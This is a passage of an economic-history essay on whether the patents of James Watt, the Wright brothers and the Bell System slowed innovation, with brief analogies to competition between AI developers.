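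Bottomley (2021), in *Did James Watt's Patent(s) Really Delay the Industrial Revolution?*, used new archival material to argue that Boulton and Watt were reluctant to sue and ultimately willing to license. According to Haber and Lamoreaux (2021), in *The Battle Over Patents*, the partners took no legal action against Hornblower until 1799, though the suit must have begun somewhat earlier because that year's judgment came on appeal. They doubted that their patent would survive a trial, and for a while they could collect royalties from many of Hornblower's customers anyway. Hornblower charged customers a third of what his engine saved them in fuel compared with Watt's, so he had a strong incentive to improve it, and he had well over a decade to try.

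Hornblower's engine may not have been very good. Bottomley's 2016 paper says that it worked poorly until the 1790s, and that the partners decided to ignore it and try the law only "when we can do no better". Partington, an early historian of the steam engine, wrote that Hornblower got scarcely more out of two cylinders than Watt got out of one. A biography of Trevithick on the website Grace's Guide suggests that the second cylinder gained almost nothing because steam at the low pressures both men used had little force left to give up by expanding. If that is right, the lack of a stronger boiler held Hornblower back more than Watt's patent did.

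Nuvolari and Scherer say the partners refused licences, while Bottomley says they granted them. These claims may be compatible. Scherer means licences for rival makers, whereas the royalties Bottomley describes came from mines that had bought a rival's engine. Such a mine could keep its engine but had to pay both Watt and Hornblower, which made Hornblower's newer design harder to sell. Bottomley accepts that this discouraged some buyers but denies that it made the design impossible to use.

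Neither camp is entirely impartial. Boldrin and Levine want to abolish patents, and the project behind Bottomley's chapter drew on gifts to Stanford's Hoover Institution from InterDigital, Pfizer and Qualcomm, which own many patents. But views on the question don't simply follow politics. MacLeod and Nuvolari (2016), in *Inventive Activities, Patents and Early Industrialisation*, still count Watt's patent among the harmful ones and call Selgin and Turner's defence of it ingenious but "not completely convincing".

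### Efficiency before and after 1800

People who think the patent did harm often quote two growth rates for the duty of Cornish engines, 3.8 percent a year from 1772 to 1813 and 8.5 percent from 1814 to 1852. The rates come from *Do Patents Encourage or Hinder Innovation?* (2008), an article from the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market group, and are repeated in an Open Source Initiative post of the same title. The underlying duties agree roughly with Nuvolari's, but he gives no annual growth rates. The article's rates are misleading because it divides the total percentage gain by the number of years instead of compounding, and because the earlier period includes thirteen years with no patent.

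| Period | Best duty (millions) | Simple average (% a year) | Compound growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1772–1813 | 10 to 26 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| 1814–1852 | 26 to 110 | 8.5 | 3.9 |
| 1772–1800 | 10 to 26 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| 1800–1852 | 26 to 110 | 6.2 | 2.8 |

Dividing the series at the patent's actual expiry reverses the result, with compound growth faster under the patent than after it. This doesn't vindicate the patent either, because nearly all of the early gain came from Watt's own invention arriving in Cornwall. The best duty reached 26 million by 1792 and stayed there for over twenty years, but the patent was in force for only the first eight.

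The years just after the patent expired in 1800 suggest that it was not the only thing slowing improvement. Nuvolari describes a period of "slackness" in which mine owners enjoyed no longer paying royalties and neglected their engines. This changed in 1811, when a group of mine managers started a monthly report on each engine's design, operation and performance, hoping to spread good practice and have engineers compete to top the list. Joel Lean, a respected manager, ran the report, and it became known as *Lean's Engine Reporter*. At about the same time, Trevithick built a pumping engine that combined high-pressure steam with a condenser. He did not patent it, and others copied it. Between 1821 and 1844, average duty rose from 28 million to over 50 million, through changes so small and numerous that William Pole, a contemporary engineer, found it hard to say who had made them.

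Nuvolari offers several reasons why competitors shared so much. No theory could predict how well an engine would perform, so comparing many engines was the best way to learn. Investors usually owned shares in several mines and profited when all of them improved. Mines hired engineers one job at a time, so engineers used published results to advertise their work. Bad memories of Boulton and Watt also discouraged Cornish engineers from patenting, though not immediately. Nuvolari lists 14 Cornish steam patents between 1750 and 1852, out of 873 in total, and six of the 14 date from 1802 to 1810. One of those six was Trevithick's, so the common claim that he never patented high-pressure steam is true only of the later pumping engine.

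In Gan's model of AI labs, complete openness slows a race because nobody can gain a lead. Openness in Cornwall had the opposite effect, probably because an engineer still gained work and reputation by building the best engine of the month.

Other things changed besides the patent's expiry and the sharing of designs. Copper mining expanded rapidly, and the mines bought new engines on which engineers could try new ideas. When the industry went into recession after 1850, average duty slowly fell, although designs were as open as before. Metalworking was also improving, which mattered most for boilers.

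### Who held back high-pressure steam?

In a high-pressure engine, the steam pushes the piston directly and can then escape into the air, so the engine needs no condenser and can be light enough to drive a vehicle. *High-Pressure, Part I* (2022) explains that the boiler was apt to explode, throwing out shrapnel and scalding steam. Watt never built an engine that worked by the force of steam alone. He spoke against high-pressure steam at every opportunity, and some people have suspected him of doing so to protect his business.

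Boldrin and Levine blame the patent. William Murdoch, who worked for Boulton and Watt, had built a version of the high-pressure engine in the early 1780s, and they say that the patent legally barred him from developing it. Their estimate of 16 years seems to run from about then until the patent expired. It assumes that Murdoch's model was nearly ready for use, and that his employers would have let him work on it without the patent, though an employer can usually stop a project it dislikes without going to court.

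Selgin and Turner (2011), in *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded*, agree that high-pressure steam developed only after 1800 but attribute the delay to other causes, including a widespread belief that such engines were too risky. In Langlois's account of their argument, inventors also doubted that the engines would save money, and the metalworking of the time was not yet good enough. Selgin and Turner suggest that the patent may have hastened the high-pressure engine by giving Trevithick a reason to avoid Watt's condenser and revive an approach that others thought obsolete.

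The dates give this some support. Trevithick grew up among Cornish mines that resented the royalty, and according to the biography on Grace's Guide, he described small cylindrical boilers for high-pressure steam in 1796, four years before the patent expired. But inventing around the patent was possible only if it was as narrow as Selgin and Turner believe. If it covered every engine driven directly by steam pressure, as Nuvolari holds, Trevithick was either infringing it or waiting for it to end. Engineers in the 1790s couldn't be sure which reading a court would adopt, and that doubt alone may have deterred some of them.

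The slow adoption of high-pressure steam after Watt's patent expired in 1800 suggests that fear and weak boilers mattered more than the patent. Cornish mines had the most expensive coal and the most to gain, yet about twelve years passed before Trevithick built the first high-pressure pumping engine of the type they adopted. His own 1802 patent may explain part of the delay, as may the explosion of one of his boilers in 1803. But the fear was not wholly independent of the monopoly, since Watt, the most famous engineer in the country, had encouraged it for years while selling low-pressure engines. He may have been protecting his business even if he was right about the danger.

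There is little sign that anyone used the delay to make boilers safer. Boldrin and Levine say that Boulton and Watt "never spent a cent" on developing the high-pressure engine, and a firm that avoids a dangerous design has no reason to learn how to contain it. The new boilers came from Trevithick, who wanted to use high-pressure steam. When high-pressure engines spread, their users still had to learn from explosions, and Langlois mentions the dangers of the boilers on American steamboats. The patent holder's caution probably saved some lives before 1800 because fewer high-pressure boilers were in use, but it left little knowledge for the people who built them later.

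### Where the effort went instead

Most engine builders continued to work without Watt. Bottomley estimates that Boulton and Watt accounted for less than a quarter of the steam engines built during the patent's term. Many of the others were older Newcomen engines, which burned more coal, but their owners paid no royalty. Near a coalfield, a Newcomen engine was often a sensible choice.

Watt himself had to work around someone else's patent. To turn wheels in factories, an engine had to convert the up-and-down motion of its piston into rotation. The simplest way was a crank with a flywheel, but James Pickard had patented it, so Watt devised a set of gears known as the "sun and planet". Boldrin and Levine consider the gears a worse solution, and Boulton and Watt adopted the crank in 1794, after Pickard's patent expired.

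Knowledge also went abroad. Anyone could read a patent's specification in London for a small fee, and in 1785 Boulton complained to the Board of Trade that foreigners were doing so and taking British inventions to countries that kept them more secret. Parliament considered several measures to stop this, but all failed because patents required publication.

Boulton and Watt controlled one component in one country, through a patent that Parliament had extended. The patent probably slowed improvements to condensing engines in Cornwall, especially in the 1790s, though nobody has measured by how much. The evidence doesn't support the claim that it delayed the industrial revolution by decades. It may have postponed some boiler explosions, but there is no good evidence that it made boilers safer. Some rivals stayed with the older engine, while others copied the condenser and paid the royalty or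 fought over it. Trevithick turned to the more dangerous design that Watt had warned against.

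## The Wright brothers' patent, 1906–1917

Wilbur and Orville Wright flew the first powered aeroplane in the United States in 1903, but by the time the country entered the First World War in 1917, it had fallen far behind Europe in aviation. The usual explanation is that the brothers' patent tied American builders up in lawsuits while France, Germany and Britain moved ahead. If that is right, it is a clear case of displacement, in which exclusive control in one country moves a technology to others. But some historians deny that the patent held anybody back, and the American government had also spent very little on aircraft.

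### A patent on balance

The hardest problem for early aircraft builders was lateral balance, or keeping gusts from tipping the machine sideways. On the Wrights' machine, the pilot lay in a cradle and shifted his body to pull a rope that twisted, or "warped", the wings. The low side then met the air at a steeper angle and gained lift, while the high side lost it. The low side also met more resistance and slowed down, which made the machine swing around. To correct the swing, the same rope turned a vertical rudder at the back.

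The brothers applied for a patent in March 1903 and received it in May 1906. Its third claim covered a flying machine whose pilot could move the outer edges of the wings to different angles at the same time. Other claims added the rudder. The brothers wrote that their invention was "not limited to this particular construction" and included anything that varied the angles of the two sides in opposite directions. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Glenn Curtiss and the Wright Patent Battles*, their application mentioned that a feature like ailerons could serve the same purpose.

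Glenn Curtiss used ailerons, which are movable flaps on the wings, in his flights of 1908. Bittlingmayer (1988) recounts in *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement* that the idea came from Alexander Graham Bell, who was paying for the experiments of Curtiss's group, and that builders in France had already tried it. By 1915 every aeroplane had ailerons instead of warping wings.

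When the Wrights sued, Curtiss argued that separate flaps were a different invention from twisted wings. Judge John Hazel, who had earlier upheld George Selden's patent on the car, rejected this argument in *Wright Co. v. Herring-Curtiss Co* (Hazel, 1913). He acknowledged that a British inventor named Boulton had patented movable side vanes in 1868, but thought Boulton's ideas too conjectural to teach anyone how to balance an aircraft. Hazel treated the Wrights as pioneers because they had succeeded where everyone else had failed, so he extended their control to a wide range of equivalents, meaning other devices that reach substantially the same result by the same principle.

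Curtiss's own testimony hurt him. To escape the claims that included a rudder, he swore that his pilots steered with the rudder and balanced with the ailerons alone. But the third claim didn't mention a rudder, so he had more or less admitted to infringing it. He also lost on the claims that did, partly because an army pilot testified that in gusty weather the ailerons had failed to level a Curtiss machine until he turned the rudder. In *Wright Co. v. Herring-Curtiss Co.* (1914), the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld Hazel's decision and added that a machine that infringes for only part of a flight still infringes.

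The Wrights came close to owning every way of balancing an aircraft by changing the angles of its wings, whereas the Supreme Court had rejected Samuel Morse's broadest claim.

### What the lawsuits stopped

The Wrights had a very strong blocking patent on paper, but it stopped Curtiss for a few months at most. They sued him in August 1909 and won an order against his company in January 1910, but it lapsed on appeal a few months later, according to the ABA Journal's *Wright brothers awarded patent on flying machine*. After losing in 1914, Curtiss hired the lawyer who had defended Henry Ford against Selden. On the lawyer's advice, he slightly changed how his pilots controlled the ailerons, and the Wright Company had to start a new lawsuit.

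According to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*, a history on a website about the brothers, the company sued nobody else at this stage, and Curtiss and many other manufacturers kept shipping aircraft. Curtiss reported sales of $6 million in 1915. Orville, the surviving brother, sold the company and its patents to New York investors that October.

Katznelson and Howells (2015), in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, conclude that the patent did not obstruct American manufacturers. They found that production, patenting and investment were rising in the years before 1917. In their summary for Oxford University Press, *How the US government invented and exploited the "patent troll" hold-up myth*, they add that the Wrights licensed their patent early and never used their court victory to shut down Curtiss's factories. They trace the claim that the patent was harmful to letters that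 officials wrote in 1917 to persuade Congress to act.

Their evidence on production is good, but it mostly concerns Curtiss, whose big customers were European governments at war. It shows that he could build aircraft in quantity, but not that American designs were keeping up. Patent counts are also a poor guide to a country's progress. Meyer (2025), in *Aeronautics patentees and their strategies, 1880-1918*, assembled data on about 14,000 aeronautics patents from around the world. His preliminary results show filings rising steeply from 1906 to 1910, then falling sharply and staying low during the war. The drop was especially marked among French and German inventors, though their countries were not falling behind.

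Matt Levy, a patent lawyer who had worked for a technology trade association, published the rebuttal *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers' Patent* in Patent Progress in 2015. In December 1916 the Wright Company's successor, Wright-Martin, asked every major manufacturer for 5 percent of its revenue, with a minimum of $10,000 a year. Levy says Katznelson and Howells treat this demand as known only from the officials' letters, but he found it reported in the *New York Times* of 19 December 1916, under a subheading warning that many firms might have to close. He also quotes a newspaper that called American aviation "dormant" in 1914, saying that everyone in the industry was afraid to move.

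The $10,000 minimum would have hurt small firms badly, because a manufacturer had to sell $200,000 worth of aircraft before that sum fell to 5 percent of its revenue. In November 1916 Britain agreed to pay Curtiss $7,675 each for training aircraft with engines. At that price, a firm that sold ten aircraft a year would have owed 13 percent of its revenue. The 5 percent that a large firm would have owed was fairly ordinary. *The Patent Wars*, a summary of Katznelson and Howells's findings, notes that European manufacturers typically paid more to use aviation patents, and that the American military was paying an 18 percent fee on machine guns.

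Levy is right that the demand was real, but it came too late to explain why America had fallen behind by the end of 1916. His 1914 newspaper report is better evidence for the standard account, since fear of a lawsuit can discourage a builder or an investor even without a court order. But it is only one report, and Curtiss's sales soon afterwards suggest that the fear didn't last or didn't matter much to firms with large orders.

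### Why Europe moved ahead

The aviation historian Tom Crouch accepts that America was far behind in aviation by 1917. Apart from navy crews in Curtiss flying boats, every American airman who flew in combat used a European-designed aircraft. But in a 2015 book review quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist, he finds little solid evidence that the lawsuits were to blame. He points instead to a congressional study of what governments spent on aeronautics between 1908 and 1913. Germany spent $28 million, and Britain, in sixth place, spent $3 million. The United States spent $435,000, less than Chile or Greece.

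European governments spent the money on aircraft and research, and each of the powers that went to war in 1914 already had an advanced aeronautical laboratory. The United States didn't open a comparable one until 1917. Europeans also offered large prizes for aircraft that flew higher, faster and farther, while American pilots mostly performed stunts in outdated aircraft for paying crowds.

The German figure probably includes airships, which would exaggerate the gap in aeroplanes. Even so, Crouch's explanation fits the facts better than the patent does. A royalty might have made aircraft somewhat more expensive, but it can't explain why Germany spent sixty-four times as much as the United States. The gap had also opened by 1913, before the Wrights won their final appeal.

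The patent therefore probably did not move aviation to Europe. European governments expected a war and wanted their own aircraft industries whatever happened in American courts. The Wrights also sued in Europe, but Invention & Technology's *The Wright Brothers How They Failed* judges that their rights would have been much harder to enforce there. If the lawsuits slowed anyone, they probably slowed small American builders. They did not slow the military competition that was driving progress in Europe. Continued competition abroad is likewise the main risk for anyone who hopes to slow an AI race by controlling a method in one country.

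The patent didn't make flying safer either. In *Esnault-Pelterie v. United States*, a court called lateral balance a factor of "extremely vital importance to safety in flight", so the Wrights in effect controlled a safety device. Strict enforcement might have pushed builders toward worse ways to balance an aircraft. Hazel described the Voisin, which had neither warping wings nor ailerons and relied on a rudder and upright surfaces at the ends of its wings. Most builders kept the ailerons and risked losing in court, putting much of their effort into legal manoeuvres and rather little into inventing around the patent. Wright-Martin's terms were about money, although its president told the *New York Times* that firms too poor to pay $10,000 couldn't make good aeroplanes.

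### How the government ended the dispute

In January 1917, with war approaching, Franklin D. Roosevelt, then Assistant Secretary of the Navy, asked the government's new advisory committee on aeronautics to deal with the uncertainty over patents. Charles Walcott, who led its work, advised President Wilson to buy the troublesome patents or condemn them, which means taking them and paying compensation. Congress soon passed a law allowing this. In March the committee proposed a patent pool, in which patent holders license their patents to one another and often to outsiders.

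Wright-Martin resisted, but by July it had joined Curtiss and the other large manufacturers in the Manufacturers Aircraft Association, which ran the patent pool. The government had threatened to condemn their patents and promised them orders. Two companies had been fighting over aileron control for eight years. Once officials wanted aircraft quickly, they ended the fight in about six months.

Each member of the pool paid $1,000 to join and $200 for every aircraft it built. Of the $200, Wright-Martin got $135, Curtiss got $40 and the association kept $25. Each company's payments would stop when its patent expired or when it had received $2 million. When Wright-Martin's payments ended, Curtiss's share would rise to $175. Members could use one another's other current and future patents for free, unless a board of three arbitrators decided that an invention was important enough to deserve a royalty.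 The pool did not cover engines.

After newspapers attacked the pool as an "aircraft trust" and the Secretary of the Navy again raised the possibility of condemnation, the members halved the royalties. On a $7,675 trainer, Wright-Martin's share would have fallen from 1.8 percent of the price to 0.9 percent, close to the 1 percent that Katznelson and Howells call extraordinarily low. Congress at the time considered 5 percent a fair royalty even for enemy-owned patents. Katznelson and Howells argue that the government, by far the largest buyer of aircraft, invented a crisis to get the patents cheaply. The evidence on prices supports them, but officials may also have sincerely feared delay, since Wright-Martin had made its demand.

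American manufacturers built 83 aircraft in 1916, 1,807 in 1917 and almost 12,000 in 1918. Supporters of the pool often cite this growth, but the United States had declared war in April 1917, three months before the members signed, and wartime orders would have raised output enormously with or without a pool. The 1916 figure also seems to leave out most of Curtiss's exports.

Germany set up a less successful aircraft patent pool in the same year. *The role of patents in the history of aviation* (Hamdan-Livramento, 2018) reports that it didn't work as intended because the designer Hugo Junkers was reluctant to share his patents. The Nazi government later forced him to contribute them.

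The US government opened the patents only to the manufacturers it wanted to buy from. After the war, Britain tried to sell thousands of surplus military aircraft in the United States. Congress failed to protect American manufacturers, and *An Industry Worth Protecting?* (2022) describes how the Wright patent served as a barrier to the imports instead. A government that wants a technology quickly can break a patent monopoly at home and still benefit from the patent against foreign competitors. An AI developer that hoped to use a patent to slow everyone down could expect similar treatment if its government decided the country was in a race.

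### Do patent pools slow progress?

In 1972 the US Justice Department sued the aircraft pool, arguing roughly that a company has less reason to invent if it must share every new invention with its competitors for free. The members gave up the pool in 1975. Bittlingmayer doubts that it had done much harm. Between 1968 and 1972 the pool added only 121 of the 1,548 new American aerospace patents, and members could still compete with better aircraft and lower prices. Douglas's share of the American airline fleet rose from zero in 1932 to 93 percent in 1944, then fell to 27 percent by 1965. These changes show that the industry stayed competitive, but not how fast aircraft would have improved without the pool.

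Lampe and Moser (2009), in *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?*, studied an older pool, the sewing machine pool of 1856 to 1877. Elias Howe and three manufacturers, including Singer, combined nine patents needed to build a sewing machine. Howe alone had been charging $25 a machine. Under the pool, members paid $5 and outsiders paid $15, and both fees later fell. The members set aside part of the fees for lawsuits.

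Lampe and Moser compared the number of patents that members and other firms received before, during and after the pool. Relative to other firms, each member received about 1.6 fewer patents a year while the pool lasted. Since firms sometimes file patents just to strengthen their position in a dispute, Lampe and Moser also collected figures on how many stitches a minute the machines could sew. Gains in speed slowed soon after the pool began, for members and outsiders alike, and recovered only after it ended.

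They suggest two reasons why outsiders slowed down. The pool was a greater threat in court than any single company, and it and its members brought many lawsuits against other firms. Outsiders also switched to an inferior stitch that the pool's patents didn't cover. This switch is better evidence of displacement than anything in the Wright case, although the effort moved to a worse method rather than to another country.

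The recovery after 1877 is harder to interpret, because the pool ended on the day its last patent expired. Firms may have started improving their machines again because the basic technology was now free, not because the pool had ended. The slowdown after 1856 is easier to attribute to the pool, since the main patents were already in force before it began.

Companies in the aircraft pool had to share their new patents, whereas sewing machine companies kept theirs. Even outsiders could use the aircraft patents on military orders. These rules made the pool less of a threat to outsiders but also reduced the reward for inventing. Katznelson and Howells hypothesize that this depressed innovation, citing a decline in patenting and a decade in which sales hardly grew. However, the end of wartime orders would have had much the same effect on sales.

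*Spillover Effects of Intellectual Property Protection in the Interwar Aircraft Industry* (Hanlon and Jaworski, 2019) has stronger evidence on how weak protection affected aircraft design. After World War I, Congress required the military to seek competitive bids for production contracts, even when one company had designed the aircraft. The Glenn L. Martin company designed a bomber, included its development costs in its bid to build 200 of them, and lost the order to Curtiss. Curtiss then lost $180,000 designing a navy aircraft that Martin won the contract to build. In 1926 Congress changed the rule to give companies the exclusive right to produce any of their designs that the military accepted.

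Hanlon and Jaworski measured performance directly, for example by the weight each square foot of wing could carry, and compared the United States with countries that hadn't changed their rules. American airframes (aircraft without their engines) had generally improved more slowly than foreign ones before 1926, but afterwards they improved faster. The patent pool remained in force throughout, so it alone can't have caused the earlier slowness, and the bidding rule probably did more damage.

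Engine development, by contrast, slowed. Engines usually came from separate companies, which had been able to protect their designs all along and so gained nothing from the new rule. After 1926 they developed far fewer new liquid-cooled engines, the type that mattered most for fast fighters, and engine power per pound grew more slowly. New American airframes increasingly flew with older engines. Hanlon and Jaworski attribute the slowdown to airframe makers charging more for their exclusive designs, which left less of the military's money for engine makers. Companies responded by merging, so that one firm made both airframes and engines.

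These results weaken the case for using exclusive control to slow a technology. The part of the aircraft that gained protection improved faster, and progress slowed in a part that the new rule didn't cover.

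## The Bell System's patents and the 1956 consent decree

In 1956 a consent decree with the US government required the Bell System, the country's telephone monopoly, to license 7,820 patents to almost anyone for free. Economists have since compared those patents with thousands of similar ones that the decree didn't cover, so the case comes closer than Watt's or the Wrights' to showing how much a set of patents slows other inventors.

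### A telephone company with a laboratory

Alexander Graham Bell's patents protected his company's telephone business until the second of them expired in 1894. Independent companies then entered the market, but the Bell company's successor, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), bought many of them. Congress decided in 1921 that local competition had no benefits and allowed AT&T to buy competitors under government supervision.

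By 1956 AT&T controlled 98 percent of U.S. long-distance facilities and 85 percent of local ones (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*). Its local operating companies bought all their equipment from AT&T's manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, which made over 90 percent of U.S. telecommunications equipment.

AT&T and Western Electric also owned Bell Labs. When it opened in 1925, nobody knew which branches of science would turn out to help telephony, so it did basic research in many of them. By 1950 it employed about 1 percent of all American scientists and engineers. Its staff worked on radar and coding machines during the Second World War, and invented the transistor in 1947 and the solar cell in 1954. As a result, 58 percent of the patents the government later freed were mainly useful outside telecommunications, in industries where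 Bell sold nothing.

### Licensing the transistor

In January 1949 the Justice Department filed an antitrust suit accusing Bell of monopolizing the equipment trade by shutting out other makers through exclusive contracts and refusals to license patents. The department wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies.

Six months earlier, Bell had announced the transistor, a small device that switches and amplifies electric current and could replace bulky vacuum tubes that often burned out. With the lawsuit pending, Bell's managers didn't want to draw attention to their market power by charging a high price for it, as Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021) recount in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*. In 1952 they began licensing all the transistor patents on standard terms. A company paid $25,000 in advance toward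 royalties of 5 percent of the transistor's selling price, reduced to 2 percent in 1953. At 2 percent, the advance covered the first $1.25 million of sales.

Bell also taught its licensees how to make transistors. About 300 scientists and engineers attended a first symposium in September 1951 and learned what a transistor could do, but PBS says they left with little idea of how to build one. Licensees learned how at a second symposium in April 1952. Accounts of how many companies attended range from 20 to 40. EEJournal accepts Bell Labs' own count of 26 American licensees and 14 foreign ones. Jack Kilby, who later co-invented the integrated circuit, attended the second symposium. Sony, then a struggling young company, bought a licence in 1953 and went on to sell more than 1.5 million pocket radios.

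Bell had other motives besides the lawsuit. The Computer History Museum's *1952* reports that Jack Morton, a Bell engineer, argued that the company would benefit from advances made elsewhere. SMECC's *1951 Transistor Symposium*, a page from a communications museum, records that the organizers of the 1951 symposium also expected it to speed up military use of the transistor. Bell's position was about as secure as a company's can be, but it still wanted transistors to improve faster because it would be a large user of them.

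One rival, the radio and television company RCA, preferred selling licences to buying them, so it reproduced Bell's results and then looked for ways around Bell's patent claims. EEJournal reports that RCA nevertheless took a licence too.

Nagler and colleagues measured the effect of the licences by counting citations, in which a new patent lists the earlier inventions it builds on. They matched 72 patents by Bell's transistor researchers with other companies' patents from the same year and technical class that had been cited equally often before 1952. Afterwards, citations to the transistor patents rose by about 135 percent of the comparison group's average. They didn't rise again when royalties fell to zero in 1956, which suggests that access mattered more than price.

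The 135 percent figure is probably too high. None of the comparison patents, which included one for a fuel-injection spark plug, really matched the transistor, and interest in the transistor would have grown after 1952 under almost any licensing terms. Nagler and colleagues acknowledge the problem and try other comparisons, which also show a large rise. They can't say whether the licences and training led to inventions that nobody would otherwise have made or only led to the same inventions sooner. But even if the inventions only came sooner, that would mean exclusive control had been slowing the field.

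### The bargain of 1956

The Defense Department depended on Bell Labs and did not want Bell broken up. In 1952 it helped Bell get the lawsuit suspended because of the Korean War. The Secretary of Defense later wrote to the Attorney General that separating Western Electric from Bell would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". The Attorney General asked Bell to suggest concessions that would do it no real harm, and in 1954 Bell offered to license all its patents at reasonable royalties. By then AT&T's shares had gained about 11 percent relative to other large companies, so investors apparently thought keeping Western Electric was worth much more to Bell than exclusive control of its patents.

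The case ended on 24 January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court makes binding. Bell had to license every patent it already held, free of charge, to any applicant except General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which already exchanged patents with it. It also had to license later patents to everyone, but could charge reasonable royalties on them. It had to stay out of every business except telecommunications. An order to license is called a compulsory licence because the state imposes it whether or not the patent holder agrees, though Bell had itself proposed a milder version.

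### How much the patents had held back

Watzinger and colleagues studied Bell patents published before 1949, so that the lawsuit couldn't have influenced what Bell chose to patent. They matched 4,533 of them with 70,180 patents held by others, by year, technical class and number of citations up to 1949. From 1949 to 1954, other companies cited both groups about equally often. In 1955, as news of the likely settlement spread, they began citing the Bell patents more often, and the difference disappeared around 1960 as the patents expired.

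They estimate that without the decree, each Bell patent would have received 0.115 citations a year from other companies between 1955 and 1960. Each received about 0.02 more than that, a rise of 17 percent, which comes to roughly 940 extra citations across all 7,820 patents over the period. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) published the final version under the same title and again found a lasting increase in innovation. When Nagler and colleagues repeated the estimate in the published study's setting but without the transistor patents, they got a rise of 16 to 17 percent. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) puts the value of the additional patents at up to $5.8 billion. But the working paper calls its own similar figure an upper bound, because it assumes that nobody would have made any of these inventions without the decree.

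The estimate implies that Bell's patents had been preventing about one in seven of the inventions that would otherwise have built on them. That is a modest slowdown, but Bell was already licensing its patents to many companies, for royalties of 1 to 6 percent of sales. A patent holder that refused to license to anyone would presumably have slowed others more.

The burden of Bell's patents fell mostly on newcomers. After the decree, young companies and individual inventors with few patents increased their citations of Bell's patents by 32 percent, while larger and older companies increased theirs by 6 percent, too small a change to distinguish from chance. Before the decree, Bell gave better terms to companies that could offer patents in exchange, and start-ups had few to offer. Four companies that already shared patents with Bell, including General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, didn't cite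 it any more often after the decree, so it's unlikely that the increase came from Bell's fields becoming more fashionable.

There is little sign that the patents had diverted much work into substitutes. If companies had been using worse methods to avoid Bell's patents, they should have abandoned those methods once Bell's were free to use, but Watzinger and colleagues found no evidence that the new citations came at the expense of other technologies. Small companies seem to have left much of the work undone rather than doing it with other technologies.

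A larger figure in the working paper is less convincing. In narrow technical fields where Bell had at least one freed patent, other companies' patenting rose by about 25 percent relative to similar fields. But the rise began in 1953, a year before Bell offered to license everything, so the decree can't explain all of it, and the transistor licences may explain some.

The decree also combined two changes, freeing the patents and barring the world's largest private company from competing with newcomers in fields such as computing. The companies with earlier agreements got the same protection and didn't respond to it, but they were already large. A start-up may have cared about it much more.

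### Why telephony didn't change

The government had sued to open up the market for telephone equipment, but the free patents had no measurable effect there. Almost all the extra citations came from inventions unrelated to telecommunications.

The reason was that Bell still owned the operating companies, which were the customers a rival needed. A rival could now legally copy a Bell telephone, but the operating companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect any telephone that it hadn't made. One witness told Congress it was "rather a useless thing" to have permission to make a product with no market. Stanley Barnes, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, had predicted this in 1954, when he called licensing at reasonable rates "only good window dressing".

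Bell's own patenting in telephony showed no sign of slowing after 1956, so a shortage of things left to invent in the field is unlikely to be the main explanation.

In other industries, patents alone had held outsiders back, so removing them let more people invent. In telephony, Bell could keep rivals out even without its patents because it decided what the networks would buy. An AI developer that lost control of an important method might likewise keep rivals out if it controlled how most customers buy and use AI.

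### Did the monopoly do better research?

Bell Labs is probably the best example of Schumpeter's argument that a large, secure firm gives research a steadier base. Few companies facing strong competition would have paid for work as remote from their products as radio astronomy. Bell could afford to because regulators set telephone rates to give it a fair return on its investment, which also meant that it lost little when others used its inventions. The decree barely hurt Bell's research. The telephone monopoly had funded the long-range work, and Bell could give up its patents without losing that money. Bell built somewhat less on its own older patents, but outsiders' use of them rose by more than Bell's fell. The staff of Bell Labs grew from 10,000 in 1955 to 15,000 in 1965, and its research shifted toward telecommunications.

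The 1984 break-up was a harder test because it ended much of that monopoly. The Justice Department had sued again in 1974 over many of the same complaints. This time AT&T had to give up its local operating companies, which became seven independent regional firms, but it kept Western Electric and long-distance service. Many people feared that Bell Labs would lose money and turn to short-term product development.

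*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compares technologies in which Bell had been active with related ones in which it hadn't. From 1982, when the parties announced the break-up, to 1990, American inventors filed 19 percent more patents a year in Bell's fields than the comparison predicts (margin of error: 7 to 31 percent). Companies outside Bell accounted for the increase. They also tried a wider variety of approaches, and telecommunications companies other than Bell raised their research spending from about 4 to 6 percent of sales. The regional companies could now buy equipment from anyone, and Western Electric's share of the old Bell companies' equipment purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986. Access to these customers helped Bell's rivals in telephony a great deal, whereas the 1956 release of its patents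 had not helped them.

After the break-up, Bell's successors filed 24 percent fewer patents than Watzinger and Schnitzer would have expected from a weighted mix of IBM, Kodak and General Electric. However, they produced about 16 more highly cited patents a year than expected from a similar comparison. The old Bell System had averaged 42.5 a year. Watzinger and Schnitzer suggest that Arrow's replacement effect had held Bell back before the break-up.

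This evidence is strong on the number of inventions but weaker on the depth of research. Highly cited patents are not the same as basic science, and the figures cover only six years after the break-up, so they would miss a later decline in long-range research. Watzinger and Schnitzer point out that work done at Bell Labs between 1982 and 1990 won four Nobel Prizes. But one was for the fractional quantum Hall effect, which physicists there discovered before the break-up took effect, and all four rewarded work done in a laboratory that the monopoly had built.

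### Reliability and safety

Bell ran the network that used its equipment, so it paid for breakdowns and had good reason to build equipment that lasted. We don't know whether competing suppliers would have built less durable equipment, because these studies measure patents and spending, not failures.

Bell also gave protecting the network as a reason to exclude other companies' equipment, even when the danger was hard to see. It fought the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fit over the mouthpiece to keep conversations private, until a federal appeals court ruled in November 1956 that customers could use their telephones in ways that helped them and harmed nobody else.

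The monopoly did make Bell less hurried. In 1989 the president of Bell Labs, Ian Ross, said that ideas were becoming products about 30 percent faster than before the break-up and that the laboratory had "a greater sense of urgency". But Bell's best-known delay had nothing to do with safety, so its slower pace may offer limited encouragement to people who want an AI developer in a secure position to take its time. Clarence Hickman built an answering machine at Bell Labs in 1934, and AT&T's management kept it secret because it feared that people would use the telephone less if their calls might be recorded.

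## The American atomic monopoly, 1943–1949

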